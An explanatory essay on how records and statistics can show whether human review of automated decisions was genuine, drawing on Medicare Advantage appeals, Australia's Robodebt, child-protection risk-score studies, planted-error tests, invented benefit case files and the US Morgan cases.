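The August draft required a company to record the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the times of the review, the evidence available to her, her access to information about the tool, the result, and her written justification. These records are good evidence that a human made the *second* decision, since they cover access, judgement and authority. However, they don't include proof that anyone carried out the result. The company should also keep that proof, such as the message reopening Ms Ortiz's application or the log entry showing that a tenant's lease was restored.

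The court order freezing enforcement during the xAI lawsuit also bars the attorney general from opening investigations into violations during the period it covers, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026). The 60-day period for curing violations applies only through 2030, as Barnes & Thornburg explain.

Zweifel-Keegan explains that, with some exceptions, California's regulations require businesses either to let people opt out of automated decisions or to give them an appeal to a human who can overturn the result.

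### What Medicare Advantage appeals show

Appeal figures for Medicare Advantage, the private US health plans for older people, support neither the claim that humans remain in control nor the claim that the AI is usually wrong. Institutions often cite successful appeals as evidence for the first claim, and critics cite them for the second. Medicare Advantage insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning that they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it.

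KFF, a US health policy research organisation, analysed the figures that insurers reported to the federal government for 2024. The last three counts in this table follow from its percentages:

| Prior authorisation in 2024 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | nearly 53 million | |
| Denied in full or in part | about 4.1 million | 7.7% of decisions |
| Denials appealed | about 470,000 | 11.5% of denials |
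| Denials overturned in full or in part | about 380,000 | 80.7% of appeals |
| Denials never appealed | about 3.6 million | 88.5% of denials |

The 380,000 reversals are strong evidence that insurers could change their decisions and often did. The first appeal goes to the insurer, where someone who did not make the original decision must consider it. If the insurer upholds its refusal, it must send the case to an outside reviewer. The figures don't show how many patients received the treatment after a reversal, or whether it came in time to help.

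#### The denials nobody appealed

The overturn rate of 80.7% applies only to the patients and doctors who appealed. If r is the share of the other denials that an appeal would have overturned, then:

share of all denials that appeals would overturn = 9.3% + (88.5% × r)

Insurers overturned 9.3% of all denials on appeal. If every denial had been appealed, the share overturned could have been anywhere from 9.3%, if none of the previously unappealed denials were overturned, to 97.8%, if all of them were. The appeal figures alone can't narrow this range.

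The value of r could be well above or below 81%. Doctors are more likely to appeal when the case is strong, which would make r lower. But some very ill patients with excellent cases may have nobody to help them appeal, which would make r higher. An overturned denial may also have been reasonable on the evidence available at the time, because the doctor may have sent a missing test result with the appeal.

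A random sample gives a better estimate of the error rate. In 2022, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services published a review of 250 randomly sampled prior authorisation denials from one week in June 2019 at 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers. Reviewers estimated that 13% of such denials concerned requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. This is compatible with the 80.7%, because the inspector general sampled from all denials and asked a narrower question. The rate may have changed since 2019.

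#### Whether AI was the cause

The federal figures don't separate decisions that involved AI from those that didn't. Overturn rates were also high before the current generation of AI tools, and an earlier inspector general report found that insurers overturned 75% of the denials of care and payment appealed between 2014 and 2016. A high overturn rate is therefore weak evidence that AI caused the errors. An investigator would need to compare similar requests that insurers decided with and without a particular tool, or before and after they introduced it.

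The plaintiffs in the nH Predict case allege that UnitedHealth reverses more than 90% of the denials that patients appeal, and they describe this as the tool's error rate. They also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, the 90% comes from a tiny and probably unusual group of patients, and almost all the denials remain untested.

### Robodebt: individual debts cancelled while the scheme continued

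Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how an institution can correct individual cases for years without fixing the cause. The government used the scheme between 2015 and 2019 to demand repayment of welfare benefits. It was automated but used simple arithmetic, not modern AI. The former judge Catherine Holmes led a Royal Commission, a public inquiry, which reported on the scheme in July 2023.

The system compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. When the two differed and the person didn't supply payslips or other proof, the system often spread the annual income evenly across the year. Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight from July to December, lost her job, and correctly reported no income while she received benefits from January to June. Her annual income was A$13,000, an average of A$500 over 26 fortnights. The system would treat her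 as having earned A$500 in every fortnight on benefits and might send her a demand for repayment.

People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could set aside the government's decision. In March 2017 a tribunal member, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaged income could not by itself establish a debt. He made five such decisions that year, and other members also set debts aside. The government did not appeal to the tribunal's second tier, whose rulings were usually public. The first tier heard welfare cases in private and did not publish its decisions, so most people with the same kind of debt could not learn of his reasoning.

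The scheme continued until November 2019, more than two and a half years after Carney's first decision. It ended when the government conceded, in a court case brought by Deanna Amato, that her averaged debt had no proper legal basis. In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund about A$721 million for some 470,000 debts.

A file from one of Carney's cases could contain an excellent record of correction, with a complaint, an independent hearing, written reasons and a cancelled debt. That record would be good evidence that the government could reverse that debt. But the ruling applied to everyone whose debt was based on the same method, and nobody used it to stop the averaging. Carney had authority only over the cases before him, and the people who could change the scheme kept it running.

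The Royal Commission recommended that the responsible departments identify tribunal decisions with wider importance, and that the tribunal publish significant first-tier decisions. For an AI-assisted scheme, the equivalent record would be a register of reversals sorted by cause. If "averaged income is not proof" were listed as the cause of five reversals, someone with authority over the method would have to sign an order to change it or a reason for keeping it. Anyone who then continued the scheme could not plausibly deny knowing about the problem.

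### What a later correction shows about the first decision

If the housing office has every record in Mrs Reid's trail, those records are strong evidence that it could correct its refusal, but they don't show that the first caseworker made an independent judgement. The office would have the same appeal process whether the caseworker studied the payslip or approved forty refusals with one click, so the likelihood ratio for independent judgement is about 1. The reviewer's careful reasons of 24 March are evidence of what the reviewer thought that day.

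The reversal doesn't prove that the first review was nominal either. A conscientious caseworker can miss back pay, and claimants often win with evidence that nobody had at the start. If the first caseworker already had the payslip, and it clearly labelled the £400 as back pay, her mistake is some evidence that she didn't read it closely. An appeal may also uncover an earlier record, such as her note from the day of the refusal. Because she wrote it before the complaint, that note could be evidence that she made her own judgment, whether or not Mrs Reid won.

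An institution could reasonably let a machine make first decisions and spend the money saved on good appeals. Claimants might get faster answers, and experienced staff could concentrate on disputed cases. UK law now allows this for many decisions if the institution provides the required safeguards. But the institution should tell claimants that a machine made the first decision and that a person will review it if they ask.

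## What patterns across many decisions add

A successful appeal shows little about how the first caseworker decided, but her other decisions may show more. Mr Hale's file contains an AI recommendation to refuse his claim and her matching refusal, which on their own barely show whether she reviewed it. If she has agreed with the tool on all of her last 300 claims, including several that it got wrong, a court has much better grounds to doubt that she did.

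Her history of reviews gives a starting estimate of how likely Mr Hale's claim is to be true. It can't settle his case, because even if nine in ten of her reviews were nominal, his may have been one of the exceptions.

### How much agreement to expect

Suppose every claim has one correct outcome, either award or refusal. The tool is right with probability a, and the caseworker, working without the tool, is right with probability h. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent:

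expected agreement = ah + (1 − a)(1 − h)

If a tool is right on 95% of yes-or-no claims, a caseworker is right on 90%, and their errors are independent, they should both be right on 85.5% of claims and both wrong on 0.5%. They should therefore agree on 86% and disagree on about 140 of every 1,000 claims. If the caseworker disagreed on only two, that suggests she was deferring to the tool.

The formula also shows why high agreement isn't suspicious in itself. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a paper on computer vision, points out that two observers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of cases without influencing each other.

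Errors are rarely independent, though, because the caseworker and the tool often use the same evidence. If an employer reports the wrong income, both may reach the wrong result. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives the similar example of a reviewer and a second model that rely on the same incorrect reference material. Suppose the caseworker and the tool are each right on 95% of claims, wrong payroll figures mislead both of them on the same 4%, and their other errors are independent. Expected agreement then rises from 90.5% to about 98%, even if the caseworker never defers to the tool.

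Researchers who compare classifiers use a measure called error consistency, which removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

In the payroll example, κ is about 0.79, far above the zero that independent errors would give. A high κ shows that two sets of errors overlap, but not whether the overlap comes from deference or from shared evidence. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) notes that κ is undefined if neither party makes any errors.

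Shared evidence can't explain every high rate of agreement. If the tool is right on 95 of 100 claims and the caseworker, unaided, is right on 90, they must disagree on at least five, however much their errors overlap. So if they agree on 99.8% of claims, either the tool changed some of her decisions or her unaided accuracy is almost the same as the tool's.

If the tool did change the caseworker's decisions, it may have improved them. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) explains how to tell by comparing the three things that judge-first recording saves (the first view, the AI output and the final decision) with the correct answer. Each of the three can be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. The tool did harm if her first view was right and she then followed a wrong output, and it helped if her first view was wrong and she then followed a correct one.

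To estimate h, an office can have caseworkers decide a sample of claims without the tool. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes periodic tests of this kind and suggests recording how often operators agree with one another. Agreement between people is useful because it can be measured without knowing the correct answers. Suppose two caseworkers decide the same claims without the tool and agree on 82% of them. With the tool, each of them agrees with it on 99.8% of those claims, so they must agree with each other on at least 99.6%. The tool is clearly changing their decisions, though the change could make them better or worse.

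The office should repeat the test, because people may lose skills they no longer practise. Gan and Gan cite a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something other than a loss of skill may explain the fall.

### No overrides in 300 decisions

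Suppose the caseworker has not overridden the tool once in 300 decisions. Her true override rate, p, could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a run of 300 agreements would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

Whether a rate below 1% is suspicious depends on how often the tool is wrong. If it is wrong in 4% of cases, she should have met about 12 errors. If she catches half of all errors and overrides nothing else, there is a 2% chance of an override in each decision, and about six overrides are expected. The chance of none is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. The result is very different for a more accurate tool:

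| Tool's error rate | Errors expected in 300 decisions | Overrides expected if she catches half | Chance of no overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 12 | 6 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 3 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 0.15 | 86% |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* claims that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero "is not reviewing". The last row shows this is too strong for a short run of decisions. But with the 4% tool, the upper bound of 1% implies that she catches at most about a quarter of its errors.

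The 4% needs a reliable source. An office can estimate it by having experienced staff decide a random sample of claims without seeing the tool's output. Successful appeals are a poor substitute because most people don't appeal. The sample should also match the caseworker's own work. If the tool makes most of its errors on new claims and she handles only renewals, the office-wide 4% is too high for her.

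### Why a high override rate proves little

A caseworker who overrides often may be careful, careless or stuck with a bad tool. The following table compares three caseworkers who each decide 300 claims with a tool that is wrong on 12 of them:

| Caseworker | Overrides | Errors corrected | Correct recommendations reversed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96% |
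| Catches half the errors | 6 | 6 | 0 | 98% |
| Overrides one claim in ten at random | 30 | about 1 | about 29 | 87% |

The third caseworker makes five times as many overrides as the second and gets much worse results. High override rates also occur in practice. In one trial described in *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a paper on people and AI answering questions together, cites a systematic review that found people under-relied on AI more often than they over-relied on it.

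Frequent overrides may also mean that the tool shouldn't be in use. The EDPS advises that if a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harmful outcomes, the organisation should fix the risks before putting it into production.

An office that worries about rubber-stamping might set a quota, such as overriding at least 5% of recommendations. The caseworker would then need 15 overrides in 300 decisions. Even if she caught all 12 errors, she would have to reverse three correct recommendations. A caseworker who read nothing could meet the quota by reversing every twentieth recommendation. Real and nominal reviewers would then have similar override rates, so an investigator could no longer use the rate to tell them apart. A maximum override rate has the same effect, because a careful caseworker would stop overriding once she reached it.

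The EDPS lists override frequency among the measures an organisation might track, which is sensible as long as managers don't turn it into a target. They can learn more by checking whether individual overrides were correct. In *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, the ICO expects organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them. Cases where reviewers agreed with the AI need checking too, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of them for rubber-stamping.

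### Planted-error tests

An office may have to wait a long time for natural errors, and may never discover some of them. In a planted-error test, it puts cases with known wrong AI outputs into the normal queue to see whether reviewers catch them. For the housing tool, the test might work as follows:

1. The office chooses a type of error that matters, such as counting back pay as regular income.
2. Staff build realistic claims from invented details, and two experts independently agree on the correct outcome of each.
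3. For some claims, the office attaches a wrong AI output. For others, it attaches a correct one.
4. The claims enter the normal queue at the normal pace, with nothing to mark them as tests.
5. The software intercepts each decision before it can trigger a letter, payment or data transfer.
6. The office counts how many wrong outputs the caseworker rejected, and how many correct ones.

Suppose a reviewer catches 13 of 20 planted errors. That is 65%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 43% to 82%, so her long-run rate might be less than half or about four in five. If the office ran 200 independent tests and staff caught 130, the interval would narrow to about 58% to 71%. A whole unit is therefore much easier to measure than one person. Still, even 13 catches rule out the possibility that she approved every output, since she would then have caught none.

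The correct outputs in step 3 matter because, as Gan and Gan point out, a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise appear to have perfect detection. They use a standard index of how well someone separates errors from correct outputs:

d′ = z(share of wrong outputs rejected) − z(share of correct outputs rejected)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If the caseworker rejects 13 of 20 wrong outputs and 1 of 20 correct ones, d′ is about 2.0. If she rejects 8 of the correct ones instead, it falls to about 0.6. A score of zero would mean she couldn't tell wrong outputs from correct ones. In an example with fairly similar rates, Gan and Gan calculate that even 100 wrong and 100 correct cases would give a standard error of about 0.25, so a test with 20 of each gives only a rough score.

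The result applies only to the kinds of error in the test. A caseworker who spots back pay may miss a payslip that belongs to somebody else. How hard the errors are to spot also matters, because almost anyone would question a monthly income of £215,000. The office can find out what a careful reviewer would catch by giving the same claims to an experienced colleague with plenty of time.

Some decisions also have no clear correct answer, which Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, identify as a problem for testing oversight, particularly where fairness is at stake. If two sales candidates are both good, an employer can't easily plant a "wrong" ranking to test a manager, but it can plant a score based on another applicant's CV, which a manager who reads the application should notice.

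#### Protecting claimants and staff

The safest test uses invented claimants, because if the office changes the output on a real claim and the caseworker misses the change, someone may lose their rent money. The software should block the effects of every test decision, and the office should remove test cases from payment records, published statistics and any data used to retrain the tool. Closed claims can be more realistic than invented ones, but they contain personal data, so staff should change identifying details.

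Tests also take time from real claimants. Twenty test claims at 6 minutes each take two hours, so the office should reduce the caseworker's target to match. The EDPS checklist recommends regular "anomaly injections" only where they don't affect individuals or harm operators' performance, and suggests measuring the accuracy and speed of the response.

Staff should know that tests take place, but not when. Knowing about the tests may make them more careful, which is good for claimants but makes the results less representative of an office without tests. Staff may also learn to recognise the invented claims, for example if they all arrive on Fridays or lack a phone number. Managers shouldn't discipline staff over a single score like 13 out of 20, because its uncertainty interval is wide. Disciplining them could also teach them to reject outputs whenever they suspect a test.

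The ICO's toolkit suggests "mystery shopping exercises", in which an organisation supplies deliberately misleading information, to make sure that reviewers' input is meaningful. It lists these as an option to consider, not as one of the ways to meet the regulator's expectations, so a British employer does not fail the ICO's standard solely by not running them. The suggestion is very brief, and the organisation has to work out the design and safeguards itself.

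The main objection is probably that testing oversight takes too much time and expertise. Langer and colleagues write that checklists take less effort, but ineffective oversight may still pass them. Empirical tests require time and expertise, they add, and the results may not apply in another setting. They suggest adding a test where a checklist doesn't give a clear enough answer. An office could start by testing the units with the fewest overrides, then retest them after a major update to the tool.

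### How review times are distributed

The capacity check shows how many files a caseworker could have read in a day, and the spread of her review times can suggest which ones she read. Suppose two caseworkers each average 6 minutes per claim. The first spends between 4 and 8 minutes on nearly every claim. The second spends 15 seconds on 80% of her claims and 29 minutes on the rest, so she can't have read most of her files during the recorded reviews.

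The short reviews may still have an innocent explanation, so an investigator should compare the times with the work involved:

| Comparison | Expected if she reads the files | Suggests nominal review |
|---|---|---|
| Short and long files | Long files usually take longer | About 40 seconds for both 3 pages and 90 |
| Clear and borderline claims | Borderline claims usually take longer | No difference |
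| Planted errors caught and missed | Missed errors may follow shorter reviews | Nearly every test case takes a few seconds |
| Start and end of the day | Some variation | Most approvals arrive in the last ten minutes |

None of these patterns proves that a reviewer read the files. If managers start to reward longer reviews, staff will leave files open for longer, and review times will lose their value as evidence, just as override rates do under a quota.

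Little published field evidence shows what a normal distribution of review times looks like. *AI, Take the Wheel* observes that data from judges and doctors show patterns of reliance but lack details such as how long they spent on explanations. An office therefore needs its own baseline, such as how long caseworkers take to decide a sample of claims without the tool.

### Differences between reviewers

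The office can also compare caseworkers, preferably after assigning claims at random. If one caseworker then overrides 2% of recommendations and another 15%, the difference probably comes from the caseworkers. Without random assignment, the second may just receive harder claims. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, similarly suggests that researchers assign advisers to students at random to separate the effect of the adviser's discretion from that of the tool.

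An auditor who searches many records for the most unusual caseworker may pick out someone whose record is due to chance. Suppose a tool is wrong in 4% of cases and each caseworker catches and overrides half of its errors. Any one caseworker has only a 0.2% chance of making no overrides in 300 decisions, but in an office of 200 such caseworkers, the chance that at least one makes none is about 37%. An auditor who finds her by searching all 200 records should test her on new claims before drawing a conclusion.

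Averages can hide good reviewers as well as bad ones. *Man and machine* describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations, apparently because they were better at picking out relevant information the algorithm lacked. The same override rate could therefore be good evidence of judgement for one reviewer and a warning sign for another. The ICO expects organisations to have a process for reviewing decisions again or overturning them, for instance if one reviewer is "rogue".

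An individual's response to a tool also changes over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study in which judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations and later drifted back towards their earlier practice. An override rate from a tool's first month may therefore be a poor guide to a decision made two years later. The best comparison for the decision on Mr Hale's claim is the caseworker's other decisions in the surrounding weeks.

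### Field studies of child protection

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced something close to a planted-error test. From August 2016, staff on the county's child-welfare hotline saw a risk score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether to investigate a report. The fault made some scores too high and others too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared decisions up to December 2017 with the scores staff should have seen.

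Some high-risk reports carried a "mandatory" label, which meant that staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Staff did not investigate 34% of all the reports with this label, and 43% of those that should not have had it. The gap of nine percentage points is better evidence of judgement than either rate, because staff who ignored the label at random would have produced no gap.

The difference was larger when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, hotline staff investigated almost 60% of those with an underestimated score and around 30% of the others. Investigators then accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests the hotline staff had noticed real risks. Staff were less successful with overestimated scores, where a similar pattern appeared only in the highest band.

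De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still see the underlying records and had learned to make these decisions before they had the tool. A new caseworker who sees only an AI summary has neither advantage. In this study, a "wrong" score means a miscalculated one, but even a correctly calculated score can be wrong about a child. The researchers say a randomised trial of this situation would not be ethically feasible, for much the same reason that an office shouldn't plant errors in live claims.

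In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar tool in a more recent randomised field trial with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five child-protection workers decided which reported families to investigate, and they could consult a risk score for a random set of families. They consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions. Children in families whose score was available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although the overall rate of investigation stayed the same.

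The teams did not achieve this by investigating more children with high scores. Grimon and Mills analysed the notes that the teams typed during their discussions, and found signs that the score had directed the teams' attention to other information, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. An auditor who measured only how often decisions matched the score could easily have missed this influence. These contemporaneous records are more informative in bulk, because a single note would not show a shift in what teams discuss.

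The trial provides better evidence that the tool helped the workers than that the workers improved on the tool. The control teams had no score, and legal and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the tool decided alone. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated how the tool would have done by itself, and concluded that teams with the tool would probably do better than the tool alone. A group that discusses each family and takes notes is also very different from one caseworker with 210 claims to decide in a day.

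### Overrides that favour some groups

Reviewers can exercise real judgement and still apply it unequally. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a 2019 study of Kentucky bail decisions in which judges overrode recommendations for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black. But in Allegheny County, they found no significant change in racial disparities after the tool was introduced. Grimon and Mills found that workers with the tool investigated low-scoring Black children less often, which brought the rate closer to that for other low-scoring children, but they urge caution because Black children made up only 4% of the sample.

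To look for unequal overrides, an office needs to know how many errors the tool makes for each group. Suppose caseworkers reverse 18 of 300 recommended refusals for native English speakers and 6 of 300 for other claimants, and every reversal is correct. If the tool wrongly recommended refusal for 36 people in the first group and 12 in the second, caseworkers caught half of the errors in both groups. If it wrongly recommended refusal for 20 people in each group, they caught 18 errors for native speakers and only 6 for other claimants. The override rates are the same in both cases, so the office needs an independent check of the recommended refusals, including those that nobody reversed, to tell which case it has.

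## One case file tested, and what no file can show

A court or complaints officer usually has to judge one decision from one file, however good the office's statistics are. In an invented example, Mr Doyle, who has a damaged spine, claims a disability benefit that depends partly on how far he can walk. His file holds 11 documents, 64 pages in all, including a letter in which his family doctor (GP) puts his limit at 50 metres and a later report in which a physiotherapist puts it at 250. An AI tool recommends refusal and drafts the reasons, and an officer refuses the claim.

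Three versions of this file follow. Each of the four elements gets one of these verdicts:

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Shown | The file would rarely look like this if the element were missing |
| Suggested | The file is likelier if the element was present, but an ordinary alternative remains |
| Not shown | The file would look much the same either way |
| Contradicted | The file would rarely look like this if the element were present |

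### Version A: 75 seconds

On Monday 4 May, the officer opens the claim at 09:40:05. She views the claim form and the GP's letter, and refuses the claim at 09:41:20. Her reasons match the AI draft except that "Mr Doyle" replaces "the claimant". The notice goes out at 09:41:21.

| Element | Verdict | Missing record that would most change it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-decision access | Shown for two documents, not shown for the other nine | Viewing and printing logs for the days before |
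| Independent judgement | Contradicted | A note from before 09:41 weighing the physiotherapist's report against the GP's letter |
| Practical command | Not shown | The permissions and daily target in force that morning |
| Power of correction | Not shown | An earlier refusal that the office reversed, with proof of payment |

Seventy-five seconds for 64 pages is just over a second a page, so she can't have read the whole file that morning. Her reasons are a bigger problem for the office than the time, because they rest on the physiotherapist's figure of 250 metres and she didn't open that report. The letter she did open supports Mr Doyle. Unless she had read the report earlier, her reasoning came from the tool.

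The one-second gap before the notice shows that she couldn't take the refusal back once she had made it. It doesn't prove that she lacked practical command, because she may have been free to award the benefit until 09:41:20. Her daily target would be better evidence. If her manager required 300 decisions in a seven-hour day, she had an average of 84 seconds for each, and the verdict on practical command would change from "not shown" to "contradicted".

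Every refusal the office sends requires an officer's click. But *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper that classifies the roles people play in running AI systems, points out that a person can be necessary to every decision and still provide no oversight.

### Version B: the same log and a thicker file

Mr Doyle complains on 18 May. Two days later the officer ticks each of the 11 documents on a checklist, under the heading "Read before decision". She also writes 900 words of reasons, comparing the two medical opinions and explaining why she prefers the later one. The checklist template copies the date of the decision, so "4 May" appears at the top of the page. Only the creation time in the document system shows that she filled it in on 20 May.

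An office facing a complaint would want a full checklist and good reasons whether or not the officer had read the documents on 4 May. These after-the-fact reasons are evidence that she had read the physiotherapist's report by 20 May, but the verdicts on access and judgement are the same as in Version A. Someone who skims the paper file could easily take this for the best of the three versions.

The ticks also conflict with the log, which records only two documents as opened. A printing log from Friday 1 May would be the most useful evidence for resolving this. If she printed the other nine documents that day, the checklist becomes believable, and the evidence shows that she had access to the whole file and suggests independent judgement rather than contradicting it. If she printed nothing and had no other way of seeing them, the checklist is false, and a court would have reason to doubt her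 other records too.

The file still doesn't show practical command, because neither new document mentions the officer's permissions or her target. Those remain the records to ask for. The file doesn't show power of correction either. The same officer wrote the long reasons to support a result she had already reached, so they are not a reconsideration, though they may resemble one. A fresh decision by another officer who had the power to award the benefit would most change this verdict.

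### Version C: a view of her own, then the tool's

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:52 | The officer locks her initial view: "Refuse. Physio measured 250 m in March. GP's 50 m predates the operation." |
| 10:03 | The software reveals the AI output, which also recommends refusal |
| 10:15 | She refuses in her own words and notes that the draft overlooked the operation |
| 10:15 next day | The notice goes out |

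The office also has a list of the 14 claims in which she overrode the tool in the past year. Managers let all 14 decisions stand, and payment records show that the claimants were paid.

| Element | Verdict | Missing record that would most change it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-decision access | Shown | An index of everything the office held on the claim that day |
| Independent judgement | Shown | Her messages and her use of other software before 09:52 |
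| Practical command | Suggested, and close to shown | Her authority to award a claim of this size on that day |
| Power of correction | Suggested for stopping the refusal, not shown for undoing it later or repairing the tool | A completed reversal, with payment and a recheck of similar claims |

Her initial view cites two documents, one of which favours Mr Doyle, and she had the AI output for 12 minutes before she decided. The index matters because a hospital letter could still have been in the scanning room, and she would then have had access to only part of his case.

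The verdict on judgement is strong because she entered a specific reason before the software revealed the recommendation. It could still be overturned by a message from her team leader that morning ("Doyle should be a refusal") or by evidence that she had pasted the file into a chatbot outside the office's system, neither of which most logs would contain.

Her 14 overrides are good evidence that she could go against the tool, but they concern other claims. If they all involved small awards and Mr Doyle's would have needed a manager's signature, she may have had less authority over his claim. The one-day hold gave someone time to stop the notice. It doesn't show that the office can restore lost benefits or fix the tool, because nobody has yet had to do either in this case.

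### What Version C cannot show

The log records what the officer did, but an investigator has to infer what she thought. The EDPS's paper on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), treats a process as in effect automated if the operator accepts an output primarily because a machine produced it. Applying that test requires knowing why the officer accepted the output. Software can log only the explanation she typed, and she may have been sincere but mistaken about her own reasons.

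This limits certainty but doesn't make the evidence worthless. Courts routinely infer intentions from conduct. But even if real and nominal reviews were equally likely beforehand, and a file like Version C were 50 times more likely after a real review, there would still be about a 2% chance that the review was nominal.

#### What she would have decided without the AI

Judge-first recording comes closest to answering this, since the 09:52 entry records her view before she saw that day's output, but it was only her first view. Without the output, she might have had doubts, kept reading and found a letter about Mr Doyle's bad days. When the output matched her view at 10:03, she may have stopped looking. In that case the output changed the outcome, even though all three entries were "refuse".

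The office would also have been different without the tool. It might have employed more officers, given each claim an hour, or sent Mr Doyle for a medical examination.

The office could measure the tool's average effect by withholding its output from a random half of claims. Suppose officers refuse 700 of 2,000 claims with the output and 600 of 2,000 without it. The output then adds about 100 refusals on balance. It may have turned 100 awards into refusals, or turned 250 awards into refusals and 150 refusals into awards. Both would produce the same totals, which don't identify the claimants whose outcomes changed. The experiment can't show whether the tool changed Mr Doyle's outcome, because the same officer can't decide his claim on the same morning both with the tool and without it.

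Some definitions of human control depend on this kind of comparison. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracing requires the system's behaviour to be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. An office can document most of that with names, training records and permissions. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to human reasons, which implies that it would have behaved differently if the reasons had been different. A single file contains only the reasons the officer actually had, so evidence of tracking has to come from other cases or from tests.

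#### Whether the refusal was right

Suppose the law counts only distances that a claimant can walk repeatedly and without severe pain. The physiotherapist watched Mr Doyle walk 250 metres once, after which he had to lie down. In that case, the officer read the evidence and formed her own view but applied the wrong test. Version C would still be excellent evidence that a human made the decision, even though the decision was unlawful.

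Version A's refusal could be correct if the tool applied the right test to accurate evidence. Janssen leaves fairness, non-discrimination and explainability out of the criterion for adequate records because they are properties of many decisions or matters of evaluation, rather than facts about particular events. A complete log of Mr Doyle's case can't show whether the office refuses people with back injuries more often than people with equally limiting heart disease.

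### The *Morgan* cases

American courts faced several of these limits long before AI, in a dispute over fees at the Kansas City stockyards. A 1921 statute let the Secretary of Agriculture set maximum fees for the agencies that sold livestock there, but only after a "full hearing". He lowered the fees in June 1933, and the agencies brought fifty suits. The dispute reached the Supreme Court four times in five years.

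In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the agencies alleged that the Secretary had signed the order without hearing or reading any of the evidence or arguments, and that he knew only what his staff had told him. The trial court struck out this allegation, but the U.S. Supreme Court restored it. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear," so if the allegation was true, the agencies had not received the hearing that the statute required.

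Under this rule, "hearing" includes reading, so an examiner may take the evidence, subordinates may sift and analyse it, and the parties may argue in writing. But the officer who makes the findings must consider and appraise the evidence that justifies them. In this case the Secretary took responsibility for the order without having listened to the oral argument. An Acting Secretary had listened to it but took no responsibility for the order. A benefits office would have the same problem if one employee read Mr Doyle's file and another signed the refusal without having considered the file.

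In his order, the Secretary stated that he had carefully considered the entire record. The Court did not treat such statements as conclusive. The same caution applies to Version B's checklist and to any claim of careful consideration that a template adds to every letter.

#### Why the Secretary should not have had to testify

By the time the case returned in 1938, the Secretary had testified about what he did. The record contained about 10,000 pages of testimony and more than 1,000 pages of statistics. He had dipped into it now and then "to get its drift". He had also read the agencies' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument, and discussed the proposed findings with officials. He then adopted 180 findings drafted by the bureau that had conducted the government's case, changing only a few of the rates. He said the order represented "my own independent reactions to the findings" of the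 bureau's staff.

The U.S. Supreme Court declined to investigate how much the Secretary had read. It held that a court should not "probe the mental processes of the Secretary" if he gave the hearing the law required, and it assumed that he had understood the evidence well enough. It still struck the order down because the agencies had not learned what the government claimed until they received the order, so they never had a fair chance to answer. The Court compared this to a judge who confers privately with one side's lawyer, lets him write the findings, and adopts them before the other side has seen them.

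The U.S. Supreme Court's 1936 and 1938 decisions in *Morgan v. United States* are at least compatible, though the government complained that the Court had reversed itself. In denying a rehearing in 1938, the Court insisted that the two were consistent. The 1936 ruling concerned a decision-maker who allegedly considered nothing. In 1938 the Court accepted that he had considered enough but faulted the procedure around him, so proof that the right person had decided would not have saved the order.

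The Secretary later issued a new order on the same fees, and the agencies' lawyers questioned him at length in court about how he had studied the record and why he had disregarded an official's memorandum. In 1941 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new order and held that he should never have had to answer these questions. It reasoned that questioning a judge this way would destroy judicial responsibility, and that the integrity of administrative decisions deserved equal respect.

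The Court allowed exceptions in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). It permitted such questioning after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, and added that where officials made no formal findings at the time, examining them might be the only way to review the decision. An agency that keeps poor records may therefore expose its staff to questioning that *Morgan* usually prevents. The *Morgan* rule protects public officials, not the employees of a private insurer.

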